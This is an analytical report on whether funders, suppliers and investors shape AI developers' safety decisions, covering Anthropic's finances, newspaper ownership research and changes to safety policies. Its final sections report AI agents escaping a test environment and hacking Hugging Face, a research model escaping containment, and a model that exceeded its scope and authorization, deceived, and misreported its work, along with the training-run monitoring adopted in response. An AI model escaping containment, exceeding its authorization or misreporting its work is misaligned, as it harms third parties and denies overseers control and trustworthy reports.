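Many customers buy Claude through their accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the cloud company keeps a fee. These sales made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Lichtenberg. The share was 48% in the first half of the year, so it must have dropped to about 40% in the third quarter.

A cloud company could promote its own models over Claude or ask for a larger fee. It can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms on its platform, which would help it compete. None of the reported terms penalises Anthropic for releasing a model late, but customers may switch to a competitor if it does. A bank that uses Claude through its Google account can try Gemini, Google's own model, without signing up with a new supplier. If the next Claude is three months late, Anthropic may lose the bank, although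 the bank could return just as easily.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's revenue responds to how its models compare with others. Growth slowed in the third quarter, and Mowshowitz thinks this was partly because customers disliked several of its recent models while OpenAI's had improved. But revenue still grew by 45% in those three months. If it can grow that much in a weak quarter, a short delay for testing is unlikely to put the company in danger.

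Anthropic also has some protection because the three cloud companies compete. If Google hid Claude from its customers, some could buy it from Amazon, Microsoft or Anthropic directly. But large companies often promise to spend a set amount with one cloud provider, and buying Claude elsewhere wouldn't count towards that amount.

### Funding that depends on targets

Google's right to tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets is the clearest way that delaying a release could lose Anthropic money. Suppose Anthropic must earn $20 billion in a quarter to unlock $5 billion from Google. It would earn $19.5 billion with its existing models, and a new model released on the first day of the quarter would add $1 billion. If Anthropic delayed the model by one month, it would earn about $20.2 billion and still meet the target, but a two-month delay would reduce its revenue to about $19.8 billion and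 it would not get the $5 billion.

The first and second months of testing each cost Anthropic $333 million in sales, but in the second month it also loses access to $5 billion. Caskey and Ozel's injury figures suggest that managers are most tempted to cut corners when a target is just within reach.

The loss would be smaller than $5 billion, because Anthropic would have to give Google something in return for its investment. Anthropic would lose only the difference between Google's terms and the next best investor's. That difference was probably small in November 2026, when investors were competing to buy Anthropic's shares, but it could be large in a year when nobody else wanted to invest.

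Google may also have less than $30 billion left to provide. EconoTimes reports that Google's $10 billion purchase in the private sale reduced the amount remaining under a financing agreement by $10 billion. If that is the agreement with the revenue targets, about $20 billion remains, which is less than a tenth of the cash Anthropic had after the offering.

Amazon had another $15 billion available for Anthropic at the end of June, according to EconoTimes. Amazon's milestones depend on computing capacity rather than revenue, according to Rijo. Releasing a model late wouldn't by itself cause Anthropic to miss a milestone, but the milestones could still discourage a long pause in which Anthropic postponed new data centres until it had solved a safety problem.

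### Broadcom's chip lease

Anthropic will pay Broadcom about $125.2 billion over five years to lease AI chips. Up to $42 billion of that can be in notes that carry 9% interest, or 13% during a breach period.

Releasing a model late wouldn't breach any of the terms that have become public. A delay would cause trouble only if it cut Anthropic's revenue so much that the company ran out of cash and missed a payment. The higher interest on the missed payment would then be a minor problem. If the rent is spread evenly, it comes to about $6.3 billion a quarter, and four extra percentage points of interest on one quarter's rent would cost $250 million a year.

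A default could do much more damage. Some kinds of default could make a large part of the lease payable at once and limit Anthropic's use of the $42 billion to pay it, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. If Anthropic defaulted after one year, and half the remaining rent became due immediately, it would owe about $50 billion.

Until that point, the notes could make it easier for Anthropic to delay a model for safety reasons. If Anthropic could use them to cover all the rent, they would last more than six quarters, and it could keep the chips while it waited for the model to earn money. But Anthropic might lose this help when it was already in default and needed it most.

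A default by Anthropic would hurt Broadcom too. In October, Broadcom announced that banks and the investment firm Blackstone would finance a new company to buy $63 billion of computing equipment for Anthropic to lease. According to the announcement, *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), Broadcom is supporting the equipment's resale value up to the amount owed to the lenders with first claim on it. If Anthropic stopped paying and nobody else wanted the chips, Broadcom could have to make up much of the loss. That gives Broadcom a reason to renegotiate before declaring a default, and gives the lenders with first claim less reason to watch how Anthropic behaves.

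### What the regulators found

In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered the companies involved to hand over information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. FTC staff reported in January 2025 that the cloud companies had acquired large equity stakes and some rights to share in the developers' revenue. The cloud companies had also gained certain rights to consultation, control and exclusivity, and access to sensitive technical and business information. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services.

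The staff were concerned about competition and did not study safety decisions. They warned that the partnerships could make it harder for other companies to get computing power and skilled engineers, and harder for developers to switch suppliers. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

The right to consultation may be the most relevant to safety, because an investor that hears about a decision early can object before anyone outside the company knows there is a disagreement. If the developer then changes its plans, there may be no broken promise for the public to notice. But the staff's findings cover contracts signed before 2025, and Anthropic's later agreements may have changed those rights.

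The UK's Competition and Markets Authority examined both of Anthropic's partnerships in 2024 and did not open a full investigation into either. In September, it decided that Amazon's partnership fell outside its merger rules because Anthropic's British business was too small. In November, it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, meaning the ability to affect a company's policy without controlling it. That finding is evidence that Google had little power over Anthropic at the time, but it is weaker evidence for late 2026, after Anthropic had signed its current minimum commitments and come to rely much more on cloud marketplaces.

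Anthropic now warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its investors, customers, distributors and competitors, and that the resulting conflicts are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". It adds that they may prioritize their own computing needs or those of rival developers they have invested in. Companies list many possible risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that any of these problems has occurred. But Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry when she led the agency, also told Axios that the companies' stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

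### Would they want faster releases?

As shareholders, Amazon and Google would probably push Anthropic to release models sooner. If a delay lowered the share price by 5%, Amazon would lose about $8 billion on its shares and another $6 billion on its unconverted notes, and Google would lose about $7 billion.

As suppliers, Google and Amazon have less reason to care about a delay, because the contracts that put pressure on Anthropic's budget also require it to make minimum payments however well its models sell. They would still lose any sales above the minimums and some marketplace fees, which had grown by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026.

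Because Amazon and Google compete with Anthropic, they might even welcome a delay to one of its models. Suppose a late model costs Anthropic's shareholders $10 billion. Google would lose $1.34 billion of that, but it would still come out ahead if customers switching to Gemini made its own business worth $2 billion more. Amazon would need a gain of $1.46 billion to break even on its shares, or $2.36 billion if it counted its unconverted notes, and its Nova models probably take fewer customers from Claude than Gemini does. Amazon therefore has more reason than Google to dislike a delay.

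Unlike the drug investor that owned two competing startups and stopped funding the slower one, Google has a reason to favour Gemini even when Claude is ahead, because it owns all of Gemini and only part of Anthropic. It could do so by supplying its new chips to Anthropic late, which would slow Anthropic down without making it more careful. A developer delayed this way might cut its testing to catch up.

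### How much Anthropic needs them

Anthropic runs its models on Google's chips, Amazon's Trainium chips and processors from NVIDIA and AMD, according to EconoTimes, so no single supplier can stop its work. But a serious dispute with Google could also affect the chips Anthropic will lease from Broadcom, because they are tensor processing units, which Google and Broadcom develop together.

Anthropic's finances are also stronger than its reported loss suggests. It reported a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that came from convertible notes and similar instruments rising in value along with its stock. Mowshowitz calculates that the business took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in those six months. A company in that position can reject an investor's demand and wait, unlike ALZA, which had two weeks of money left.

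The suppliers also need Anthropic. It will probably be Broadcom's largest computing customer in 2027, according to KSL, when Broadcom expects about $115 billion in revenue from AI chips. Amazon's private investments rose in value by $62.9 billion between January and September 2026, mostly because of its Anthropic shares, according to Lichtenberg. Amazon would risk those gains and a $110 billion contract if it cut off Anthropic's computing power over a safety test, so Anthropic could reasonably ignore a threat to do so.

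Smaller threats are more credible because carrying them out would do the supplier little harm. Amazon or Google could deliver new capacity a few months late, for example, or offer worse terms on the next contract. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more computing power than it has already ordered, so it will have to negotiate again. Amazon and Google probably have the most influence in those negotiations, and their influence will grow if chips become scarcer or Anthropic runs low on cash.

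Amazon and Google are not publicly known to have blocked a safety decision at Anthropic. This suggests they don't often give orders, because such a dispute would be hard to keep secret at a company whose staff care so much about safety. It is only weak evidence against quieter influence, since managers could drop a costly plan before anyone objected to it.

### What the redactions hide

Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts before publishing them. According to Rijo, the hidden terms include the price of the chips, the revenue targets for Google's funding, the amounts of capacity that unlock Amazon's funding, and several of the prices at which notes convert into shares. American rules allow this for information that a company keeps private and considers unimportant to investors.

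The undisclosed revenue targets matter most for safety. If Google's target for a quarter is half of what Anthropic expects to earn, delaying a release by several months would not affect the funding. If it is 98%, Anthropic could lose the funding by delaying a few weeks. Outsiders don't know which case is closer to the truth, so they can't tell whether Google's money influenced the timing of a release just before a deadline. Anthropic could publish how many months it could delay a release and still meet a target, without revealing the target itself.

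The prospectus also leaves out some of the relationships. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the prospectus with the filings of Anthropic's suppliers, investors and data centre hosts and counted 18 ties. In only four did each side name the other. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, disclosed that Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to it, but Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention Akamai.

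## Do owners and advertisers change what the press says about danger?

Outsiders usually can't tell what an AI developer has left out of a risk report. A newspaper's omissions are easier to check, because much of the news also appears in public records. Newspapers also promise to report facts that may hurt the advertisers and owners who fund them, much as AI developers promise to publish test results that may put off customers and investors.

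### Car makers that advertise

Car makers must tell the American road safety regulator when they recall a vehicle for a safety defect, so there is an official list to compare with news coverage. Beattie, Durante and colleagues (2021) studied how US newspapers covered recalls between 2000 and 2014. They found that newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years.

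Newspapers printed less about the faults of car makers that advertised heavily in them, even though their readers were probably more interested in those faults. Car makers tend to advertise where people buy their cars, so a newspaper full of one company's advertisements probably has more readers who drive its cars. A lack of reader interest is therefore unlikely to explain the reduced coverage.

The effect was especially strong for severe recalls, which do the most damage to a manufacturer's reputation. Resource dependence theory predicts this pattern. It is also the worst pattern for readers, because they most need to hear about severe defects.

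Newspapers favoured their advertisers less when they competed with other newspapers for readers, but more when they competed with online platforms for advertising. Suppose a story about a car recall would cost a paper $50,000 in advertising. If it is the only paper in town, it can drop the story and few readers will notice. If a rival prints the story and ignoring it would cost the first paper $60,000 in revenue from readers, it does better to print it too. But once car makers can easily move their advertising online, printing the story might cost $100,000, and the paper does better to drop it.

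Beattie and colleagues also present suggestive evidence that less coverage of recalls is associated with more fatal car accidents. The link is plausible, because drivers who haven't heard about a recall won't take their cars in for repair, but many other things affect road deaths.

Car makers' advertising can influence coverage of recalls without any car maker threatening anyone. Beyond car recalls, Gurun and Butler found in 2012 that newspapers cover local companies, whose advertising they rely on, more favourably than companies from elsewhere.

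### Private equity and local newspapers

An owner has more power than an advertiser because it can decide how many reporters a newspaper employs. Private equity funds owned about 5% of American daily newspapers in 2002 and about 23% in 2019. *Local Journalism under Private Equity Ownership* (Ewens, Gupta and Howell, 2022) covers 1,610 newspapers over roughly that period, including 262 that private equity had owned at some point. It compares the changes at newspapers after private equity bought them with the changes at other newspapers in the same years.

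After private equity firms took over newspapers, the share of articles about local government fell by about a tenth and the total number of articles fell by 17%. A newspaper that used to print 1,000 articles, a third of them on local government, would now print about 830, about 250 of them on local government. National politics took up a larger share of the paper, mainly because there was less of everything else.

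The number of editors fell by 8.9% and the number of reporters by 7.3%, although the figure for reporters is less certain. The number of interns and freelancers, who cost less, did not fall. *The New News Barons* (Peterson and Dunaway, 2023) found a larger effect at 211 major newspapers, where investment owners cut an average of nine reporters and editors, or about 14% of the newsroom.

The new owners kept some papers open. Ewens and colleagues estimate that about 11 more of the 262 papers would have closed if they had failed at the same rate as other papers. Axios' *Independent newspapers disappear as private investment firms take over* (2025) reports a similar contrast in more recent data from Northwestern University. But even at the rate for other papers, only about 17 of the 262 would have closed. The other 245 or so would probably have survived under different owners, so in most of these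 towns the new owners made the paper thinner without saving it from closure.

Private equity firms don't choose newspapers at random, and circulation was already falling at the ones they bought, so the results for circulation are hard to interpret. The results for local news are more convincing, because coverage of local government did not clearly decline until after the purchase. Voter turnout in county council elections also fell, by 0.8 percentage points from an average of about 9%.

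These owners had no obvious wish to protect local politicians. But reporting on a council takes a reporter's time and can be used in only one town, while a story about the president can run in fifty papers. Similarly, an AI developer can cheaply run a standard set of questions on every new model, but looking for dangers specific to one model takes skilled people months. A developer under pressure to save money could keep publishing risk reports of the same length with less original testing.

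### The stations that Sinclair bought

Sinclair Broadcast Group, which owns nearly 200 American television stations, bought 14 more in September 2017. *Local News and National Politics* (Martin and McCrain, 2019) uses transcripts from 743 stations to compare the newly bought ones with competitors in the same cities. The share of airtime that Sinclair's new stations gave to national politics rose by about three percentage points, an increase of about a quarter, mostly replacing coverage of local politics. Their coverage also moved to the right, by about as much as a typical station differs from the average.

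Sinclair can save money by making one national segment and sending it to every station, which can explain the increase in national coverage but not why the segments leaned to the right. Viewer demand doesn't seem to explain either change, because the stations' audiences shrank slightly, if they changed at all. The political shift therefore looks like the owner's choice.

In contrast, a smaller study of six stations found no clear conservative shift after Sinclair took over (University of Colorado Boulder, 2021). It found less coverage of party politics and a continued decline in local news at five of the six. Martin and McCrain's result deserves more weight because they had far more data and compared stations within the same city. But only ten of the stations Sinclair bought in 2017 produced their own news, and their transcripts covered just four months after the purchase.

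### One rich owner

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, bought *The Washington Post* in 2013. In *How Jeff Bezos Brought Down the Washington Post*, Ruth Marcus, a former editor and columnist there, recalls a meeting where he told the staff that he could give them "financial runway", because a paper that keeps shrinking becomes irrelevant. He did so for several years. The paper grew from 35,000 digital subscribers to about 2.5 million and made a profit in some years.

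| Date | Bezos's decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Buys the paper for $250m and pays for it to expand | The newsroom grows by about 85% at its peak |
| October 2024 | Blocks an endorsement of Kamala Harris for president | More than 300,000 digital subscribers cancel by Election Day |
| February 2025 | Tells the opinion pages to defend "personal liberties and free markets" and leave opposing views to others | The opinions editor resigns; more than 75,000 subscribers cancel within days |
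| February 2026 | Supports cutting a third of the staff | More than 60,000 subscribers cancel within a week |

Blocking the endorsement drove away more than 12% of the *Post*'s digital subscribers, according to NPR's *Bezos' changes at 'Washington Post' lead to mass subscription cancellations* (2025), so the paper's financial losses can't explain the decision. Bezos said he wanted to win back readers who thought the press was biased. Martin Baron, the paper's former executive editor, thinks Bezos was afraid of Donald Trump. Amazon and Bezos's space company, Blue Origin, have federal contracts worth billions of dollars a year, so a hostile president could cost him far more than the *Post* ever would.

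Bezos had much the same conflict of interest in Trump's first term. Marcus, who resigned over the new opinion policy and is otherwise very critical of Bezos, writes that he stood by the paper then, though this threatened to cost him billions in contracts. In October 2024 Bezos acknowledged that his wealth could either protect the paper or compromise it, and wrote that "only my own principles can tip the balance from one to the other". The *Post* had the same funder throughout, but because it relied on one owner, its protection still depended on whether he changed his mind.

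Losses explain the layoffs much better. The Washington Post began losing money in 2022 (Tobitt, 2026, *Washington Post 'on track to break even' after four years of losses*). It lost $77 million in 2023, before any of the boycotts, and about $100 million in 2024. Executive editor Matt Murray told staff in a memo that visits from search engines had fallen by nearly half in three years (Tobitt, 2026, *Washington Post to cut one-third of all staff*).

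The cancellations added to the Post's $100 million loss but were probably not the main cause. The cheapest digital subscription costs $40 a year, according to Mediaite's *More Than 60,000 Washington Post Customers Canceled Subscriptions*. At that price, the 375,000 cancellations in late 2024 and early 2025 would cost the paper $15 million a year. Even at three times the price, they would account for less than half of the loss, and the paper replaced many of the lost subscribers, often at a discount.

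Bezos could have kept covering the Washington Post's losses, but he no longer wanted to, so the paper made cuts similar to those a nearly bankrupt owner would have had to make. The Bloomberg Billionaires Index put his fortune at $261 billion, so a loss of $100 million was about 0.04% of it. He had reportedly wanted to halve the newsroom's budget, according to Newser's *Inside the Washington Post Cuts* (2026).

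Michigan Public's *Bezos orders deep job cuts at 'Washington Post'* (2026) notes that Caroline O'Donovan, the reporter who covered Amazon, was among the journalists who lost their jobs. Her layoff is weak evidence that she was singled out for that coverage, because the *Post* reportedly laid off about three-quarters of its 20-person technology team. If the team's cuts had been random, she would still have had about a 75% chance of losing her job.

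How The Washington Post spends its next profits would be better evidence of why it has no dedicated Amazon reporter. Deck (2026), in *The Washington Post nears breakeven after "hundreds and hundreds of millions"*, quotes a statement that the newspaper was close to breaking even by November 2026. Its chief executive has promised to reinvest profits in journalism. If the Post hires widely again but still assigns no reporter to Amazon, a shortage of money will no longer be a good explanation.

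### When a government stops paying

Independent news outlets in poor or authoritarian countries often can't support themselves with advertising or subscriptions, and many relied on American grants. In 2023 the US Agency for International Development supported 6,200 journalists and 707 news outlets, according to its own fact sheet. Congress had set aside about $268 million for independent media in 2025, but the government froze that money in January as part of the same withdrawal of funding that hit other nonprofits.

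The damage depended heavily on how much of an outlet's income came from the US government. Meduza, a Russian news site in exile, lost about 15% of its budget and had to cut staff, but it kept publishing with money from readers and other donors. Radio Free Asia, which reports on countries such as China and North Korea, got nearly all its money from Congress through a separate agency. In May 2025 it announced that it would lay off about 280 people in Washington, about 90% of its staff there, and it stopped producing news at the end of October.

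Reporting on corruption or pollution stopped at most of these outlets because of a political decision in another country, although they had done nothing to annoy their funder.

### Do firewalls work?

Many newspapers have an editorial firewall, a rule that the paper's owners and advertising staff don't decide what its reporters write. At the *Post*, it separates the newsroom from the business staff and the opinion pages. When Bezos changed the opinion pages in 2025, Murray told senior editors he had heard nothing to suggest that Bezos wanted to interfere with the news.

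This makes the *Post* a useful test, because its news and opinion pages both covered subjects in which its owner had a financial interest. In June 2026 Paul Farhi, a former *Post* reporter, examined the paper's coverage of data centres, which are a large part of Amazon's business. He reports in Washingtonian's *The Washington Post Loves Data Centers* (2026) that he couldn't find any editorials or opinion columns from the previous six months that opposed building them. The opinion pages often failed to mention Bezos's interest. The news pages generally disclosed it, and they reported on noise, air pollution and the strain on water and electricity supplies. One front-page story described local opposition to an Amazon data centre in Ohio.

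Some of the opinion pieces concerned safety directly. In October 2025 a *Washington Post* editorial urged Washington's city government to approve self-driving cars faster and called safety "a phony excuse" for delay. Amazon's self-driving car company, Zoox, had named the city as its next market less than three weeks earlier. The editorial didn't mention this, according to Michigan Public's *'Washington Post' editorials omit a key disclosure* (2025).

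The contrast between the news and opinion sides is good evidence that the firewall protected individual news stories. It is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because Bezos had openly told the opinion pages to favour free markets, and an editor who believes in free markets may support data centres whoever owns the paper. But a belief in free markets doesn't explain the missing disclosures, which the *Post* used to make on both sides.

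A firewall doesn't protect the newsroom's budget. Bezos apparently never told a Washington Post reporter to drop a story, but the paper still lost more than 300 of its roughly 800 journalists. A firewall also doesn't stop editors from thinking about money on their own. Most large American papers had firewalls in the years Beattie and colleagues studied, and regular advertisers still got gentler coverage.

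Firewalls also depend on staff who will complain. In 1999 the *Los Angeles Times* published a magazine issue about a new sports arena and agreed to share the advertising profits with the arena, without telling the journalists who wrote it. When the paper's journalists found out, more than 300 signed a protest, and the paper investigated itself and published the results. The journalists could protest because they had a shared professional rule to cite. AI researchers who write risk reports have no rule as old or as widely accepted.

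### Ownership by a trust

The Scott Trust has owned *The Guardian* since 1936, so the paper has no private owner. The trust exists to keep the paper independent. It pays no dividends and has an endowment of more than £1 billion to cover losses.

In February 2015 *The Guardian* and other papers reported that HSBC's Swiss bank had helped clients avoid tax, and HSBC paused its advertising with *The Guardian*. That month Peter Oborne resigned as chief political commentator of the privately owned *Daily Telegraph*. He accused it of playing down the story to keep HSBC's advertising, which the *Telegraph* denied. If Oborne was right, both papers faced the same pressure and only *The Guardian*, which was backed by a trust, resisted. But ownership may not explain the difference, because the papers also had different politics and readers, and *The Guardian* had worked on the story for months.

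*The Guardian*'s endowment may matter more than its ownership by a trust, because a trust without money would have had to worry about HSBC's advertising too. Even with the endowment, *The Guardian* announced plans in 2020 to cut up to 180 jobs, including 70 in editorial. The trust also agreed in December 2024 to sell *The Observer*, its Sunday paper, although journalists had gone on strike to prevent the sale. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect directors, but it has no fortune that could replace an investor's money.

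Ewens and colleagues offer broader evidence on newspaper ownership, although not on trusts. When newspapers moved to family or independent ownership, they published more about local government than under private equity. But newspapers outside private equity closed more often. Owners who care about more than profit seem to produce better coverage, as long as they can afford to keep publishing.

### From newspapers to risk reports

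If AI developers behave like newspapers, pressure from funders will more often lead them to omit findings or describe them briefly, and will rarely lead them to publish anything false. The most serious findings will be especially affected, because publishing them would do the developer the most damage. Competition could help if outsiders tested the same models and published what they found, since a developer would then look worse for having stayed silent. Competition for investors' money would encourage silence, as competition for advertising did among newspapers.

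A newspaper mostly reports on other companies, while a developer's risk report is about its own product. A developer would have a reason to play down bad results even without investors, so an omission wouldn't show that investors had caused it. Outsiders also can't count what is missing, because there is no official list of dangerous AI abilities as there is of car recalls.

Customers are also a weaker check on AI developers than readers are on newspapers. More than 300,000 people cancelled their subscriptions to the *Post* over one unpublished editorial, but few people choose an AI model for its risk report, and many wouldn't notice if the next report were shorter.

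Investors' interests also differ from advertisers'. A car maker gains if nobody reads about its recall, but an investor in an AI developer could lose a great deal if a hidden danger led to a disaster. The investor therefore has a reason to want thorough testing and to see the results, though it may still prefer that the public doesn't see them, at least until it has sold its shares.

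## Have safety commitments moved with developers' finances?

Developers publish their safety policies with dates, so outsiders can compare each change with the company's finances at the time. A finding left out of a risk report, by contrast, can go unnoticed. If funders are the main cause of weaker commitments, we would expect developers to weaken them when they need money, and OpenAI and Anthropic to weaken theirs more than Google and Meta do.

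| Date | Change | Money at the time | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to May 2024 | OpenAI promises a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling advanced AI, then dissolves the team | $10bn from Microsoft in January 2023; next large round in October 2024 | It was spreading the team's work across the company |
| February 2025 | Google drops its ban on AI for weapons and makes its safety rules depend partly on what rivals do | Its parent, Alphabet, had earned $100bn in 2024 | A "global competition taking place for AI leadership" |
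| April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to relax its rules if a rival releases a risky system | Round of up to $40bn agreed two weeks earlier | A rival might release such a system without comparable safeguards |
| May 2025 | Anthropic applies stricter safeguards to a new model, a week after narrowing one of them | $3.5bn raised in March | It couldn't rule out that the model needed them |
| July 2025 | Meta refuses to sign the EU's code of practice | $62bn profit in 2024 | The code went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" |
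| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause whatever its rivals do | $30bn raised 12 days earlier | Stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" |
| August 2026 | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some of its training | Operating loss of $10.9bn from July to September | It needed time to meet its own safety standards |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses again and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The same quarter | The model "didn't quite meet the bar" |

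The table doesn't fit the prediction well. Google is the richest company in it and weakened its rules before OpenAI did. Anthropic gave up its strictest promise just after raising more money than it ever had, and OpenAI showed the most restraint in a quarter when it was losing more than $100 million a day.

### The computing power OpenAI promised

OpenAI's 2023 pledge is the best example supporting the view that commercial needs crowd out safety. The company promised a share of its computing power to a new "superalignment" team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. In May 2024 both men left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down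 its requests for chips.

OpenAI could have said that it wasn't late, because the pledge ran for four years. The pledged fifth also applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. According to its finance chief, the company had about 0.2 gigawatts of capacity in 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity is about 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 2025 capacity.

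The promise would therefore have become easy to keep if OpenAI had waited. A chip shortage can explain why the team didn't get the promised chips in its first year, when any chip it used couldn't serve ChatGPT's customers, but not why OpenAI dissolved the team instead of providing them later. Nobody has reported that Microsoft, which supplied the chips, asked for the cut, so the pressure probably came from OpenAI's own product plans.

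### Promises that depend on what rivals do

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared frontier safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they commonly include conditions for halting development. One of these frameworks, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, has two danger levels. OpenAI may not release a model at the "High" level until it has reduced the risks enough, and a model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards even during development. An internal group recommends the safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice.

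In a February 2025 progress report for a summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) said it "remains committed to fulfilling the voluntary commitments" it had made at earlier summits. Two months later it revised its Preparedness Framework, adding a clause that says it "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

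SoftBank had just agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, which makes the timing look suspicious, but its known condition concerned OpenAI's corporate structure. Google had also made a similar change in February, without an investor to satisfy. Google wrote in its revised framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. This could let the whole industry lower its standards together, they warned, and each company would still be following its own policy.

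OpenAI, Meta and Google also relaxed their limits on military use within 13 months of each other. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, though it kept a ban on developing weapons. Meta made an exception for American defence agencies in November 2024, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. Meta and Google had large profits while OpenAI had large losses, so a shared cause, such as competition or the prospect of government contracts, is a more likely explanation than pressure from OpenAI's investors.

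The same pattern appears in how developers test models and publish the results. In March 2025 Google released an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and 60 British politicians later accused the company of breaking a promise made at an earlier summit. That April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine new models, down from several months for GPT-4.

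Google and Meta have strengthened some rules too. In September 2025 Google added harmful manipulation and the possibility of a model resisting shutdown to the risks in its framework. Meta, which had long promised to let anyone download its models, said in July 2025 that it would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 it replaced its framework with one that also covers loss of control. Keeping a model private protects Meta's sales as well as the public, so its motive for doing so is hard to judge.

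### Anthropic's rewritten pause

In 2023, after FTX's collapse, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. It kept a related promise in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. But a week earlier, it changed its policy so that its security no longer had to protect against some of its more sophisticated employees. Under the old requirement, Anthropic might have had to delay the model.

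The larger change came on 24 February 2026, when a new version of Anthropic's policy separated what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the strict conditions for pausing became recommendations for the industry. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it thinks both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. In return, it promised to publish detailed risk reports every three to six months.

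Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". If a careful developer stops, careless ones may continue without it, and this is true whoever funds the developer. The argument also suits investors, so it doesn't show whether money influenced the decision. But Anthropic had closed its $30 billion round before it changed the policy. If it had been trying to reassure those investors, changing the policy first would have made more sense.

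Anthropic may have been thinking of later investors, since it raised money again in May and went public in November. Its frequent fundraising makes it hard to link any of its policy changes to investors by timing alone. Anthropic held at least five large funding rounds, including the public offering, in the 21 months from March 2025 to November 2026. The first came at the start of that period. If a change in the two months before any of the other four counts as suspicious, eight of the 21 months are suspicious. A policy change on a random date would then have a nearly two in five chance of looking as if investors had caused it.

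### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The incident led OpenAI to pause "much of its model development" for two weeks, according to Seetharaman. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a narrower pause, in which the company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks well, on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August.

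OpenAI admitted that it hadn't previously monitored every training run in which a model could use tools. Under the new rules, automated systems monitor all such runs for its most capable models, and staff are expected to pause a run if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind was false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. The 2023 pledge used the same fraction, but for different work. OpenAI had a stronger commercial reason to pay for it this time, because a model that attacks other companies can expose OpenAI to lawsuits and drive away customers.

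On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that another model, Astra, was Critical at hacking. It slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required for Critical models, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

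It is also one of the few cases where a written rule visibly changed what a developer did, but the delay was short. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and released the model two days later, 27 days after the first announcement. It limited the model to businesses at first to give them time to fix weaknesses in their systems, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). This shows that OpenAI would accept a four-week delay to follow its rules, but not what it would do if the safeguards took a year.

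The second pause was broader. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, says the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI later said this decision put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to the summary in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

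During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version it had planned for October. Its own researchers had raised safety concerns about the model, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on telling users what it had done. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* adds that the model showed more deception in the tests than the earlier one.

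No published rule required OpenAI to shelve the model, so the company went beyond its commitments. But it might have done the same if it had cared only about profit, because businesses don't want to pay for an AI agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work.

On the same day, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the proposal shows a stronger intention but is not yet a commitment that outsiders could enforce.

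### What the restraint cost

OpenAI hasn't published the cost of its pauses. The Next Web reported that it took in $10 billion from July to September and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it was spending about $1.6 billion a week. If a third of that paid for training and the first pause left all the training capacity idle for two weeks, the pause would have wasted about $1.1 billion, or a tenth of the quarter's loss. The true figure was probably lower, because the pause covered only some of the training and OpenAI could use many of the chips for other work.

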